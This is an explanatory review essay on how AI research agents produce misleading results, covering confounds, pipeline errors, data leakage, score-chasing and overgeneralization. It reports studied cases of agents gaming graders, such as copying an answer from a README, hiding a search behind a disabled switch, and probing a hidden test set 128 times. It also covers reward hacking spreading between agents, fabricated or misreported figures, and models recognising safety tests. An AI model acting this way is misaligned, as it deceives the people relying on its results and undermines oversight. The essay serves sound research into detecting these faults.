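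The grader also found that the agent had compared its trait directions in weight space with random directions, but not with the change from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Without that control, the agent couldn't tell which changes came from the cheerful text and which would come from any extra training. The honesty experiment includes such a control, a group trained on ordinary dialogues.

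### When changing two things at once is legitimate

A team that only wants a better product may not need to know which change improved it. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that spent 31 days improving a model for ranking search suggestions. The agents tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. Meta then tested the resulting model against the existing one on live users, and the number of searches rose by 0.23% ± 0.15%.

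That final test appropriately changed many things at once, because Meta had to decide whether to launch the whole package, but it shouldn't be used as evidence for any single change. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the 325 acceptances as search decisions. After they redesigned the system, the share of changes accepted rose from 15.6% to 29.6%, but they say this isn't a controlled comparison because they had altered the objective, the agents' notes and the search procedure together.

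Comparisons are harder when two changes depend on each other. A new method may work best with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) than the old one. If the agent keeps the old rate for both, it puts the new method at a disadvantage. If it picks the best rate for each, it changes both the method and the learning rate. Picking the best rate for each is usually better when the question is which method to use, provided that both methods get the same amount of tuning. The claim is then about each method when properly set up. An agent studying why a method works has more reason to hold every setting fixed.

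Meta's agents had to make "one coherent change per candidate", specifically to avoid confounds, but this rule still left room for judgment about what counts as one change. One of the ten changes that contributed most to the final model both removed a smoothing term and changed the weight of an objective, and the results table labels another "compound".

Testing changes only one at a time also has a drawback, because it can miss changes that help only in combination. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ran a single experiment at a time and reverted any change that didn't improve the score. The paper acknowledges that this forces a greedy search, which moves from one small gain to the next. Such an agent would never find the pair of changes in the invented example, which add 6 points together but nothing separately.

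### Designs that separate the effects

The basic remedy is to change only one thing in each arm of the experiment. *NanoResearch* (2026) makes this a written rule for its agents, which must remove or simplify exactly one component and keep the data, training schedule and evaluation script the same. If removing the component makes the model much smaller, the agent adds a control of matching size. The rule also requires agents to switch components on and off within one program, because separate scripts can diverge unnoticed.

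A factorial design runs every combination of the factors, like the table of data and training length. It deliberately changes two things at once, and it is the only one of these designs that measures interactions directly. All four scores help to estimate both effects, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of each average effect is 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a single pair of models. But the number of arms doubles with each added factor, so ten factors would take 1,024.

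When a system has many components, adding them one by one to a basic version and removing them one by one from the full version takes fewer runs than testing every combination. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), about a system of business agents, reports a field trial that couldn't separate the effects of the control structure, the supply of knowledge and the evaluation because all three had changed together. The developers then added and removed components in this way, running each arm 13 times on the same cases. Removing one set of control gates lowered one measure of performance by 22.5 points. Removing retrieval changed that measure by only 4.2 points but sharply reduced another, the F1 score. If adding a component has a much larger effect than removing it, or the reverse, the component probably interacts with the rest.

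Matched tuning means giving both arms the same number of trials, the same training budget and the same information. This isn't always possible. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and set both to "high" reasoning effort, but neither company discloses how much computing that setting uses. The study could therefore match only the setting's label, and the paper reports this limitation.

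Running several seeds reduces noise but takes a lot of compute. With the variation seen in the honesty experiment, reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take 28 seeds per condition. Some systems therefore do extra runs only in doubtful cases. AutoScientists immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations and reruns a smaller one with a second seed, which must also beat the current best. This rule is still lenient. If a change has no effect, and its two scores and the current best all come from the same distribution, both runs will beat the current best about a third of the time.

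Meta's agents trained an unchanged copy of the model alongside each group of candidates, and accepted a change only if it beat the copy by a margin that Li and colleagues based on the average difference between such copies. If the noise is roughly normal, a useless change would beat that margin about a fifth of the time, so chance could account for a good share of the 325 acceptances. The live test is much better evidence that the combined changes worked.

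*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes another approach, which lets the agent search freely and audits the best version afterwards. The audit measures how much the score varies by seed, retrains the best version with fresh seeds, and then prunes its individual edits. This limits the compute-intensive runs to one candidate instead of hundreds, but it can't recover a good idea that the search discarded because of an unlucky seed.

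Agents can run controlled ablations when the software around them requires it. *AblateCell* (2026) has an agent reproduce a published result before it removes any components, so that each ablation starts from a baseline known to work. On three models that predict how cells respond to interventions, it identified the components that mattered with 93.3% accuracy. It relied on field knowledge that its developers built in, and they haven't yet extended it to other kinds of research.

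## Unchecked assumptions about code, data and environment

Every experiment rests on pipeline assumptions, which are things that must be true of the code, data or machine for a number to measure what the agent says it measures. For example, an ablation that changes exactly one component is meaningless if the script never loaded that component. The numbers in a confounded comparison can still be correct, but if a pipeline assumption is false, the number doesn't measure what the agent thinks it does.

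An experiment on a language model usually depends on at least five assumptions. The code must implement the method the agent describes, the training and test data must be separate, failed requests must not count as results, and nothing outside the agent's loop may alter its files. In many experiments, the model must also be unable to tell that it is being tested. A false assumption often doesn't cause a crash, so the agent gets a plausible number and carries on.

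### Code that doesn't match the method

In the audit by Fei and colleagues, the AI judge found that the code departed from the stated method in 72.1% of the 800 runs. One agent studying the gravitational waves from a small body orbiting a black hole claimed to use second-order self-force equations, a very accurate method, and cited a real calculation based on them. Its code instead contained a short polynomial with coefficients the agent had typed in. The agent then concluded that second-order equations were essential for LISA, a planned space-based detector, although the difference it had found between first and second order came from its own polynomial.

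The 72.1% may overstate the problem. The formal definition compares the code with the agent's proposal, and researchers often change a plan for good reasons. A change becomes an error when the final report still describes the old plan. Fei and colleagues also don't say how well the judge agreed with experts on this pattern. The judge found a related fault in 60.5% of runs, where it couldn't trace some of the report's claims to any executed code or log. One agent reported that removing half of a small network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules, but the results file gave 1,191.4 both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the number while writing the report.

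Agents often start on the right method and abandon it when it proves hard to implement. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra call this implementation drift in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, their account of four research attempts, three of which failed. Their agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate the experiments, and Claude Code to write and run them.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
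|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents with no prior training together | Failed during execution | Implementation drift, training-data defaults |
| Planning inside a learned model of an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, poor scientific judgment |
| Training a model of an environment with a different measure of error | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, training-data defaults |
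| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training | Accepted paper | Training-data defaults, lost context |

The second idea was to train a tree-search planner together with the model of the environment. The job hit its time limits with 1% of the training steps complete. Claude Code treated the slowness as a bug and rewrote the script around actor-critic, a simpler and more familiar method that it called "vastly more efficient". The new script might have run, but it could no longer test the idea.

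"Training-data defaults" are a related problem, in which the agent falls back on whatever was common in its training text. When told to search for the latest version of a software library, Claude Code skipped the search and installed an old one. It also loaded a dataset using standard column names, despite instructions to handle that dataset's own fields. When something crashed, it often blamed the library and went back to the version it remembered. Defaults that run without crashing, such as reading the wrong column, are harder to notice than outdated commands that crash, and can affect the results.

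Trehan and Chopra responded by giving the agent library documentation just before it was needed and making the agent write and check the code before running anything. They didn't measure how much this helped, and the agent still returned to old library versions after errors. Four attempts with 2025 models can't show how common drift is, but the audit by Fei and colleagues found similar mismatches in newer models. The successful idea was the easiest to implement, since it analysed models' answers and needed no training loop. People rather than the agents stopped most of the failed experiments, which the system might otherwise have written up as papers.

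### Training data that overlaps the test

Accidental leakage can happen even when an agent has been told to prevent it. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous research program for building software that recognises songs at live shows by the band Goose. One task was to decide whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn told the program to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split.

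The program had randomly split pairs of recordings, rather than individual recordings, between the training and test sets. Recording A could appear with B in training and with C in the test, so the classifier could score well by recognising A. If each recording appears in ten pairs and 80% of pairs go into training, the chance that a given recording in a test pair was absent from training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. When Meiklejohn had the split corrected, the audio classifier scored lower, though it still found some useful signal.

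Meiklejohn then started again with stricter written rules, which reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The agent repeated this rule correctly in its plan, but its code opened 22 of the recordings while the agent was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing blocked access to them. This is one developer's account of one project, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make this error.

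Leakage can account for most of an impressive result. According to Maier, one agent in the study of 936 agents audited its own submission after a warning from the agents' journal about gaps between code and claims. It found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Knowingly using such answers would be score-chasing, but this agent corrected the error itself.

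### Errors recorded as results

Experiments on language models often involve sending thousands of requests to a company's servers. An agent that sends them too quickly gets rate-limit errors instead of answers. In the honesty experiment, if the server rejected 50 of the 500 marking requests for each model trained on the new dialogues, and the script scored every missing mark as zero, the mean would fall from 54% to 48.6%. Nearly all of the 6-point gain over the controls would disappear.

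Maier reports that some of the 936 agents made this kind of mistake on a larger scale, plotting thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Such errors can easily look like a real trend because they don't occur at random. If a system sends more requests in later rounds, more of them fail, and its score declines even if the model hasn't changed. A script can also wrongly raise a score. The journal's agent editor found one that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

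Fei and colleagues include this mistake in a broader category, reporting a side effect of the pipeline as a finding, which the judge found in 52.4% of runs. In one run, an agent rebuilt a method that estimates a person's body-clock time from gene activity and tested it on synthetic data. The program estimated about 11.5 hours for every sample. It was right to within two hours 16.7% of the time, the rate expected from guessing (4 hours out of 24). The agent concluded that the method relies on complex patterns found only in real biological data, but it hadn't ruled out a bug, which would explain the constant answer at least as well.

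### Changes from outside the loop

The code that runs in an experiment can differ from the correct code an agent wrote. The overnight training loop that O'Reilly described used a linter, a program that checks code for errors and style and can tidy it. Each time the agent saved the training script, the linter changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3 before the experiment ran. The agent missed this because it checked its changes in Git, the version-control system that stored each experiment, and the linter changed the file afterwards. The loop's owner noticed only after experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and estimated that about four hours of computing had been lost.

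The linter may also have confounded the comparisons. If the best score so far came from a run at 0.5, every new idea was tested at 0.3 against that score. The linter may not explain the whole plateau, since such loops tend to run out of easy gains anyway. The article doesn't report a rerun with the linter switched off, which would have shown how much of the plateau it caused.

Data files left over from abandoned research can also contaminate new analyses. After abandoning two lines of research, Meiklejohn had the program delete them from the project folder, but a later inventory found 1,120 of their data files still in shared storage. A new analysis had loaded 131 of these to set a numerical cutoff. Removing those 131 files barely changed the result, but the program had no record of where each file came from, so nobody could have known in advance that the effect would be small.

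### Tests that the model can recognise

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of a research agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see the file name, it has a strong hint that the test is for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

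The example is hypothetical, and renaming the file might not be enough. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The summary adds that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that models can identify an author from subtle clues in a text that a human reviewer might miss.

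Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters much more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that recognises a maths exam still has to solve the problems, but one that recognises 500 questions about imaginary books as an honesty test could admit ignorance there and keep making up answers for ordinary users. A control group removes this bias only if both groups of models recognise the test equally often, and training on honesty dialogues might make a model better at recognising honesty tests.

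### A failed hypothesis or a broken implementation?

A bug that hides a real improvement produces the same results as an idea that doesn't work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new methods work, and that a correctly coded experiment detects a working method 90% of the time and never gives a false positive. If the code is known to be correct and the experiment shows no gain, the chance that the method works is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a bug that would hide any gain. A working method then fails to show a gain with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance that the method works despite showing no gain rises to 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or 27%. An agent that hasn't checked its code should therefore be much slower to drop the idea.

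In one run audited by Fei and colleagues, an agent dropped a good method because of a fault it had caused itself. It was trying SwinIR, a strong existing model for restoring images. A single pass took 73 seconds, and then the program hung. The agent decided that such models were broken or too slow on its GPU. In fact, processes it had killed earlier were still occupying the GPU. The agent noted this at one point but still used weaker models and finished below the best published result.

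Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, tested a remedy called SAGE. Many research agents respond to a failed experiment by writing a single critique and acting on it, which commits them to the first explanation that comes to mind. SAGE first checks whether the run produced any measurement. If it didn't, SAGE repairs the code. If it did, a language model proposes three to five explanations for the poor result, each supported by evidence from the run, and labels each one a flaw in the method or in the experimental design. A separate model call, prompted to be sceptical, corrects the labels and scores each explanation's severity from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then determines what to do about the most severe:

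| Severity | Flaw in the method | Flaw in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local fix | Make a local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Revise the method, keep the hypothesis | Revise the design |
| 0.8 or above | Abandon the hypothesis | Overhaul the experiment |

As a further safeguard, another model judges whether the run produced valid data. If it is at least 60% confident that the data is valid, SAGE must refine the experiment and can't take either of the drastic steps in the bottom row. This protects genuine negative results, which the system might otherwise discard as failures.

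Ma and colleagues ran SAGE on 12 research topics, half of them in machine learning, and compared it with the same system using a single critique. SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 topics and the simpler version on 5. Two of the simpler version's failures came from faults in the surrounding software. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the simpler version on 5, and SAGE did better on all four topics where they differed. If the versions were equally good, all four differences would favour the same version one time in eight, so the evidence that SAGE is better is encouraging but not strong.

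SAGE's repairs on one forecasting topic show why a single fix may not be enough. The first script had no working entry point and produced nothing. After SAGE repaired it, the script gave scaled errors of 23 and 49. A scaled error is a forecast's error divided by that of a naive forecast, so 1 means no better than naive. Even 23 is implausible for a standard method, and SAGE traced the problem to a wrong denominator. An agent that stopped after the first repair would have been left with wrong results.

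Getting a measurement doesn't ensure a good paper. A strict AI reviewer gave papers from both versions only 2 or 3 out of 10. SAGE checks the numbers in a paper's tables against measured values, but it doesn't check the description of the method. One of its papers named Friedman-1 as its dataset when the code had used California Housing. Ma and colleagues found similar errors in papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, and they consider checking a written method against the executed code an open problem.

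### Simple checks

An agent can easily test some pipeline assumptions with a known-answer test, which runs the whole pipeline on a case where the correct result is known. In the honesty experiment, the agent could replace the trained model with a two-line script that always answers "I don't know", which should score 100%, and then with one that always invents an answer, which should score 0%. If the first script scored 90%, the agent would know that a tenth of the marks were wrong.

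Reproducing a published result can also show whether the code and data work as assumed. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that claimed its simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network. The network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, though the agent noted that over 60% was typical. The agent should have repaired the network before comparing the two models.

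A shuffled-label test checks for leakage. The agent randomly reassigns the correct answers across the whole dataset before running the pipeline as usual. The inputs then have no real relationship to the answers, so the score should drop to about chance. If it stays clearly higher, the test answers are reaching the method by some other route. For example, the agent may have used the full dataset to choose which inputs to keep before setting aside the test data. Shuffling wouldn't have exposed the leak in the Goose project, though, because the pairs that shared a performance would have received unrelated labels.

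An agent can guard against that leak with an overlap test, which lists the items in the training and test sets and stops the run if any appear in both. The test has to compare the right kind of item. Comparing performances would have revealed the leak in Meiklejohn's sets, but comparing pairs of recordings would have missed it because no pair appeared in both. Exact matching also misses near copies, such as reworded questions, and an agent usually can't check what data a company's model was originally trained on.

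For changes like the linter's, O'Reilly suggests a three-line file integrity check before every experiment. The agent can store a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, and confirm that it still matches just before the run. Having the training program log the settings it loads would also catch a value that something overrides later. Identical outputs are another warning sign. On one of its statistics topics, SAGE detected that conditions meant to differ had given bit-for-bit identical results because the script never varied them.

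Meiklejohn argues that such checks have to run automatically and stop the experiment when they fail, because the written rules in the Goose project had prevented very little. But the checks are also code and can have bugs. SAGE's table checker misread the commas in large numbers and blanked out 24 correct values in one paper, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000". Ma and colleagues found the bug and restored the values, but a known-answer test on a table of correct large numbers would have caught it sooner.

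## Score-chasing and selective reporting

An experiment can pass all of these checks and still mislead if the agent runs it twenty times and reports only the best result. Selective reporting means choosing which results to report after seeing them.

In the honesty experiment, an agent that wrote five sets of questions and reported only the one with the largest gain would be reporting selectively, even though every number was real. Loosening the marking model's instructions would be score-chasing, even if the agent reported every run. Lottery-farming, where an agent resubmits nearly the same work until noise raises its score, is both.

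An agent can chase scores or report results selectively without meaning to deceive anyone. It might try three analyses and settle on the one that seems to suit the question best partly because it gave the clearest result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that simply inspecting the data before choosing an analysis can make the reported p-value wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Score-chasing can be just as innocent if the agent believes the score is the goal.

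### How luck turns into a finding

Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5% of the time. If an agent runs k independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each needs a p-value below 1%, and the chance of any false positive drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The agent has to count every test it ran, including those it abandoned.

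Picking the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose that n submissions are equally good, and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. The best score will beat the true one by about 1.5 standard deviations on average if n is 10, and by about 2.5 if n is 100. For example, if every model has a true accuracy of 60% and answers its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard deviation is 2.2 points:

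| Equal submissions | Average best score | Gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 63.4% | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 65.5% | 5.5 points |

If the agent scored the winner again on new questions, it would get 60% on average.

The gain from luck is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves, and the best of 100 models gains 2.7 points.

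Real submissions also differ in quality, so the winner is usually somewhat better as well as lucky. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise is still 2.2 points, only 1²/(1² + 2.2²), or 17%, of the winner's lead over the average submission is real. The best of ten would score 3.7 points above average but be only about 0.6 points better. So a wide search can be worth running, as long as the agent doesn't treat the winning score as the winner's true accuracy.

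### Searching for a significant result

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of reporting a significant result, at 54%. GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%, and the highest was 98%. Picking the best of about 15 independent tests would produce a rate of 54%, and picking the best of about 41 would produce 88%. The request practically invited the agents to search for a result, so the rates may be much lower when a user asks for a test of one specific hypothesis.

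Some of the agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but the corrections were too small because the agents had used the data to decide which comparisons to count. If an agent looks over 50 possible comparisons and formally tests the five most promising, correcting for five comparisons is not enough.

An agent can also favor significant results without noticing, even when it tries not to. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not. By contrast, on data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis whatever the result.

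Gunsilius and colleagues measured this by replaying the agents, which is hard to do with human researchers. Their method draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. It then sorts the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher. A fresh copy of the agent analyses samples from both groups. If it picks the original analysis with frequency a₁ in the first group and a₀ in the second, the corrected p-value is

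p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03, and the copies pick the same analysis 80% of the time when it looks good and 20% when it doesn't. The corrected value is 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the two frequencies are equal, the p-value doesn't change. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. The correction can't fix a bug or a confound, and it takes many extra agent runs. The agent also has to pick the same analysis fairly often, which is unlikely if the user asked only for something interesting.

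Agents seem to search less for a favorable result when someone else has fixed the question. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) instructed Claude Code and Codex to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but neither increase was clearly more than noise. The instruction affected Claude Code's written verdicts more than its estimates. In one run, Claude Code loosened its significance threshold to use a result with p = 0.10.

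*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar test that included some tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The correct response was to report that. When the prompt encouraged a search for a particular result, accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Their overall accuracy held steady or rose, so an average over all tasks would have hidden this drop.

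### Controlled tests of two early systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in automated machine-learning research: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2.

They invented a problem to make sure that neither system had seen it before. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a program that predicts the label.

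In the first experiment, each system had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, which ranged from easy to very hard. The names were random codes, and the order changed from run to run. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, which is careless but doesn't favour any particular result. AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices evenly when it was given only the names. When it was also given the best existing score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, up from 18.0%. High existing scores showed which benchmarks were easy, and choosing those would make a new method look good.

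To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers. AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues read the code and found that the system had replaced the data with a sample or with synthetic data of its own, rather than looking at the answers. Its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs.

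To test for the third fault, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many different colours. They added noise that lowered one or the other. A dishonest system would report whichever was higher. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both, but in many runs it replaced both with a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

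The most serious problem appeared in the fourth experiment. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates in which the same candidate was best in training, validation and testing. They reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. A system that kept its test data for the final evaluation would choose the same candidate as before.

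| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The developers caused much of this bias by showing the test scores to the model that makes the choice, and they could remove it by hiding those scores. An agent in such a system will report inflated results even if it follows its instructions exactly.

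Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four faults. For each fault, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For selection after the fact, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, since the logs contain the experiments that the paper leaves out.

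Even with the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the projects that had no faults. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. Luo and colleagues had to plant many of the faults by hand, especially leakage and misused metrics, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

The rates from these experiments are out of date because both systems ran on 2025 models. AI Scientist-v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini. The designs are still useful, because anyone can reverse the test scores in a current system and see whether its choices change.

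### An answer from a README and a search behind a switch

Newer agents find more inventive ways to score well. In the audit by Fei and colleagues, the judge found leakage or work fitted to the grader in 81 of 800 runs. The rate ranged from 2 in 100 runs for GPT-5 mini to 17 in 100 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fei and colleagues associate this fault mainly with the 30 tasks that have an explicit target. If all 81 cases came from those tasks, 34% of the runs on them would be affected.

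In one of these runs, the agent had to train a model to solve differential equations from examples. The README, a file describing the task, gave the exact solution to one of the equations, u(x) = sin(πx). The agent calculated sin(πx) at each test point and submitted the results without ever opening the training data. Its error was almost zero. The agent had carefully checked that the formula met the equation's boundary conditions, and it disclosed that it had used the README. But it hadn't done the task, which was to build a model that could learn solutions from data.

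Another agent had to search for the modification of a quantum error-correcting code that leaves the fewest errors. It submitted a program that contains a real search but runs it only if someone changes the setting QEC_RUN_SEARCH from 0 to 1. The grader never does this, so the program returns a stored answer. Again the agent did not hide this, and a comment in the code explains how to turn the search on.

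Fei and colleagues think the agent probably found the stored answer by running the search in an earlier session. If so, the answer is legitimate, and a user who needed only that answer would have little reason to object. But the score would mislead a user who wanted a program that could search for other answers, because the graded program did no searching.

A third case closely resembles the best-of-n calculation. An agent had trained classifiers to detect attacks on computer networks and needed to set each one's alarm threshold. It wrote a script that sent candidate thresholds to the grader, read back the accuracy on the hidden test set, and kept the best. The log records 128 calls to the grader. The judge accepted the run as valid because the classifiers were genuine, but Fei and colleagues attribute much of the run's lead over the best published result to this tuning. The agent should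 have set aside part of the training data and used it to choose the thresholds.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up such tricks from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to write ABORT if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

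Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
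| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In another experiment, 44% of Luna agents cheated when they could not see an accepted cheat, and 96% did when they could see one.

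The 33% in the second row comes from that single statement about acceptance. When Vaid gave the statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that saw an empty record without the statement, 4 of 68 cheated. The statement describes how the system decides and doesn't permit cheating, but many agents treated it as permission. One agent reasoned that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". These agents broke a written rule, but they may have believed it no longer applied, which is different from trying to deceive someone.

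Other agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass. This helps explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem, where the record was empty. The rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so in this experiment the effect depended mostly on the earlier conversation still being in the context window.

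Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early, holding it to 12% in the networks. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted by the system. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

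The choice of model mattered even more than the warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so the result may not hold for the company's other models. All the tasks were short programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A team of research agents shares code and scores in much the same way, but it can usually make some progress honestly.

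### Why did the open-ended runs show so little cheating?

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their shadow evaluations. Before the runs, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The main agents delegated work to subagents, which misreported results five times. The main agents caught every case because they were instructed to double-check.

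The difference from the other studies comes partly from how reward hacking is defined. Kirgis and colleagues counted a paper as reward hacking only if it deceived its reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked doesn't meet that definition. The human researcher who graded the Personas paper wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". This comment suggests selective reporting but doesn't establish which choices the agent made after seeing the results.

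In the audit by Fei and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fitted its work to the grader or leaked data in 9 of 100 runs, and it overclaimed or hid negative results in 86. Both rates come from the same model, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

The type of task probably matters more. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no automatic score they could raise with a stored answer. They could have tried to fool their AI reviewers, but they could also finish honestly by submitting a paper with a negative result. Vaid's agents could only fail the test or write ABORT. Fei and colleagues warn that giving agents a score in open-ended research would create a new target to game.

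The sample is also very small. If Opus 4.8 fitted its work to the grader in 9% of all runs, whatever the task, two runs would have an 83% chance of including no such case. A better test would give the same model the same research questions many times, with an automatic score in half of the runs and without one in the rest.

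## Conclusions wider than the evidence

An agent can run a clean experiment, report every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

An agent can draw too wide a conclusion by overgeneralizing, which means making a claim that covers more models, datasets, scales or tasks than it tested. For example, "Training on the new dialogues improves honesty" is an overgeneralization because the honesty experiment tested one small model on one type of question. Overselling means hiding or playing down bad results to make the work look better than it is. Fabrication means reporting something that never happened, such as an experiment that nobody ran.

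A reader can often spot overgeneralization by comparing a paper's claims with its description of the experiments. Overselling is harder to spot without the logs, which contain the results the agent left out. To detect fabrication, a reader has to check whether the run or source behind a claim exists.

### How one result becomes a general claim

Suppose an agent finds that method M fails to beat a baseline on a 3B model (one with 3 billion parameters), using six datasets that the agent made by hand. It could draw any of these conclusions:

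| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| M didn't beat the baseline in these six tests | None, if the code is correct |
| M doesn't help this model | Datasets from the full range of intended uses, not made by the agent |
| M doesn't help models of this size | Other 3B models, from several developers |
| M doesn't help language models | A wide range of sizes, up to the largest models anyone would use M on |
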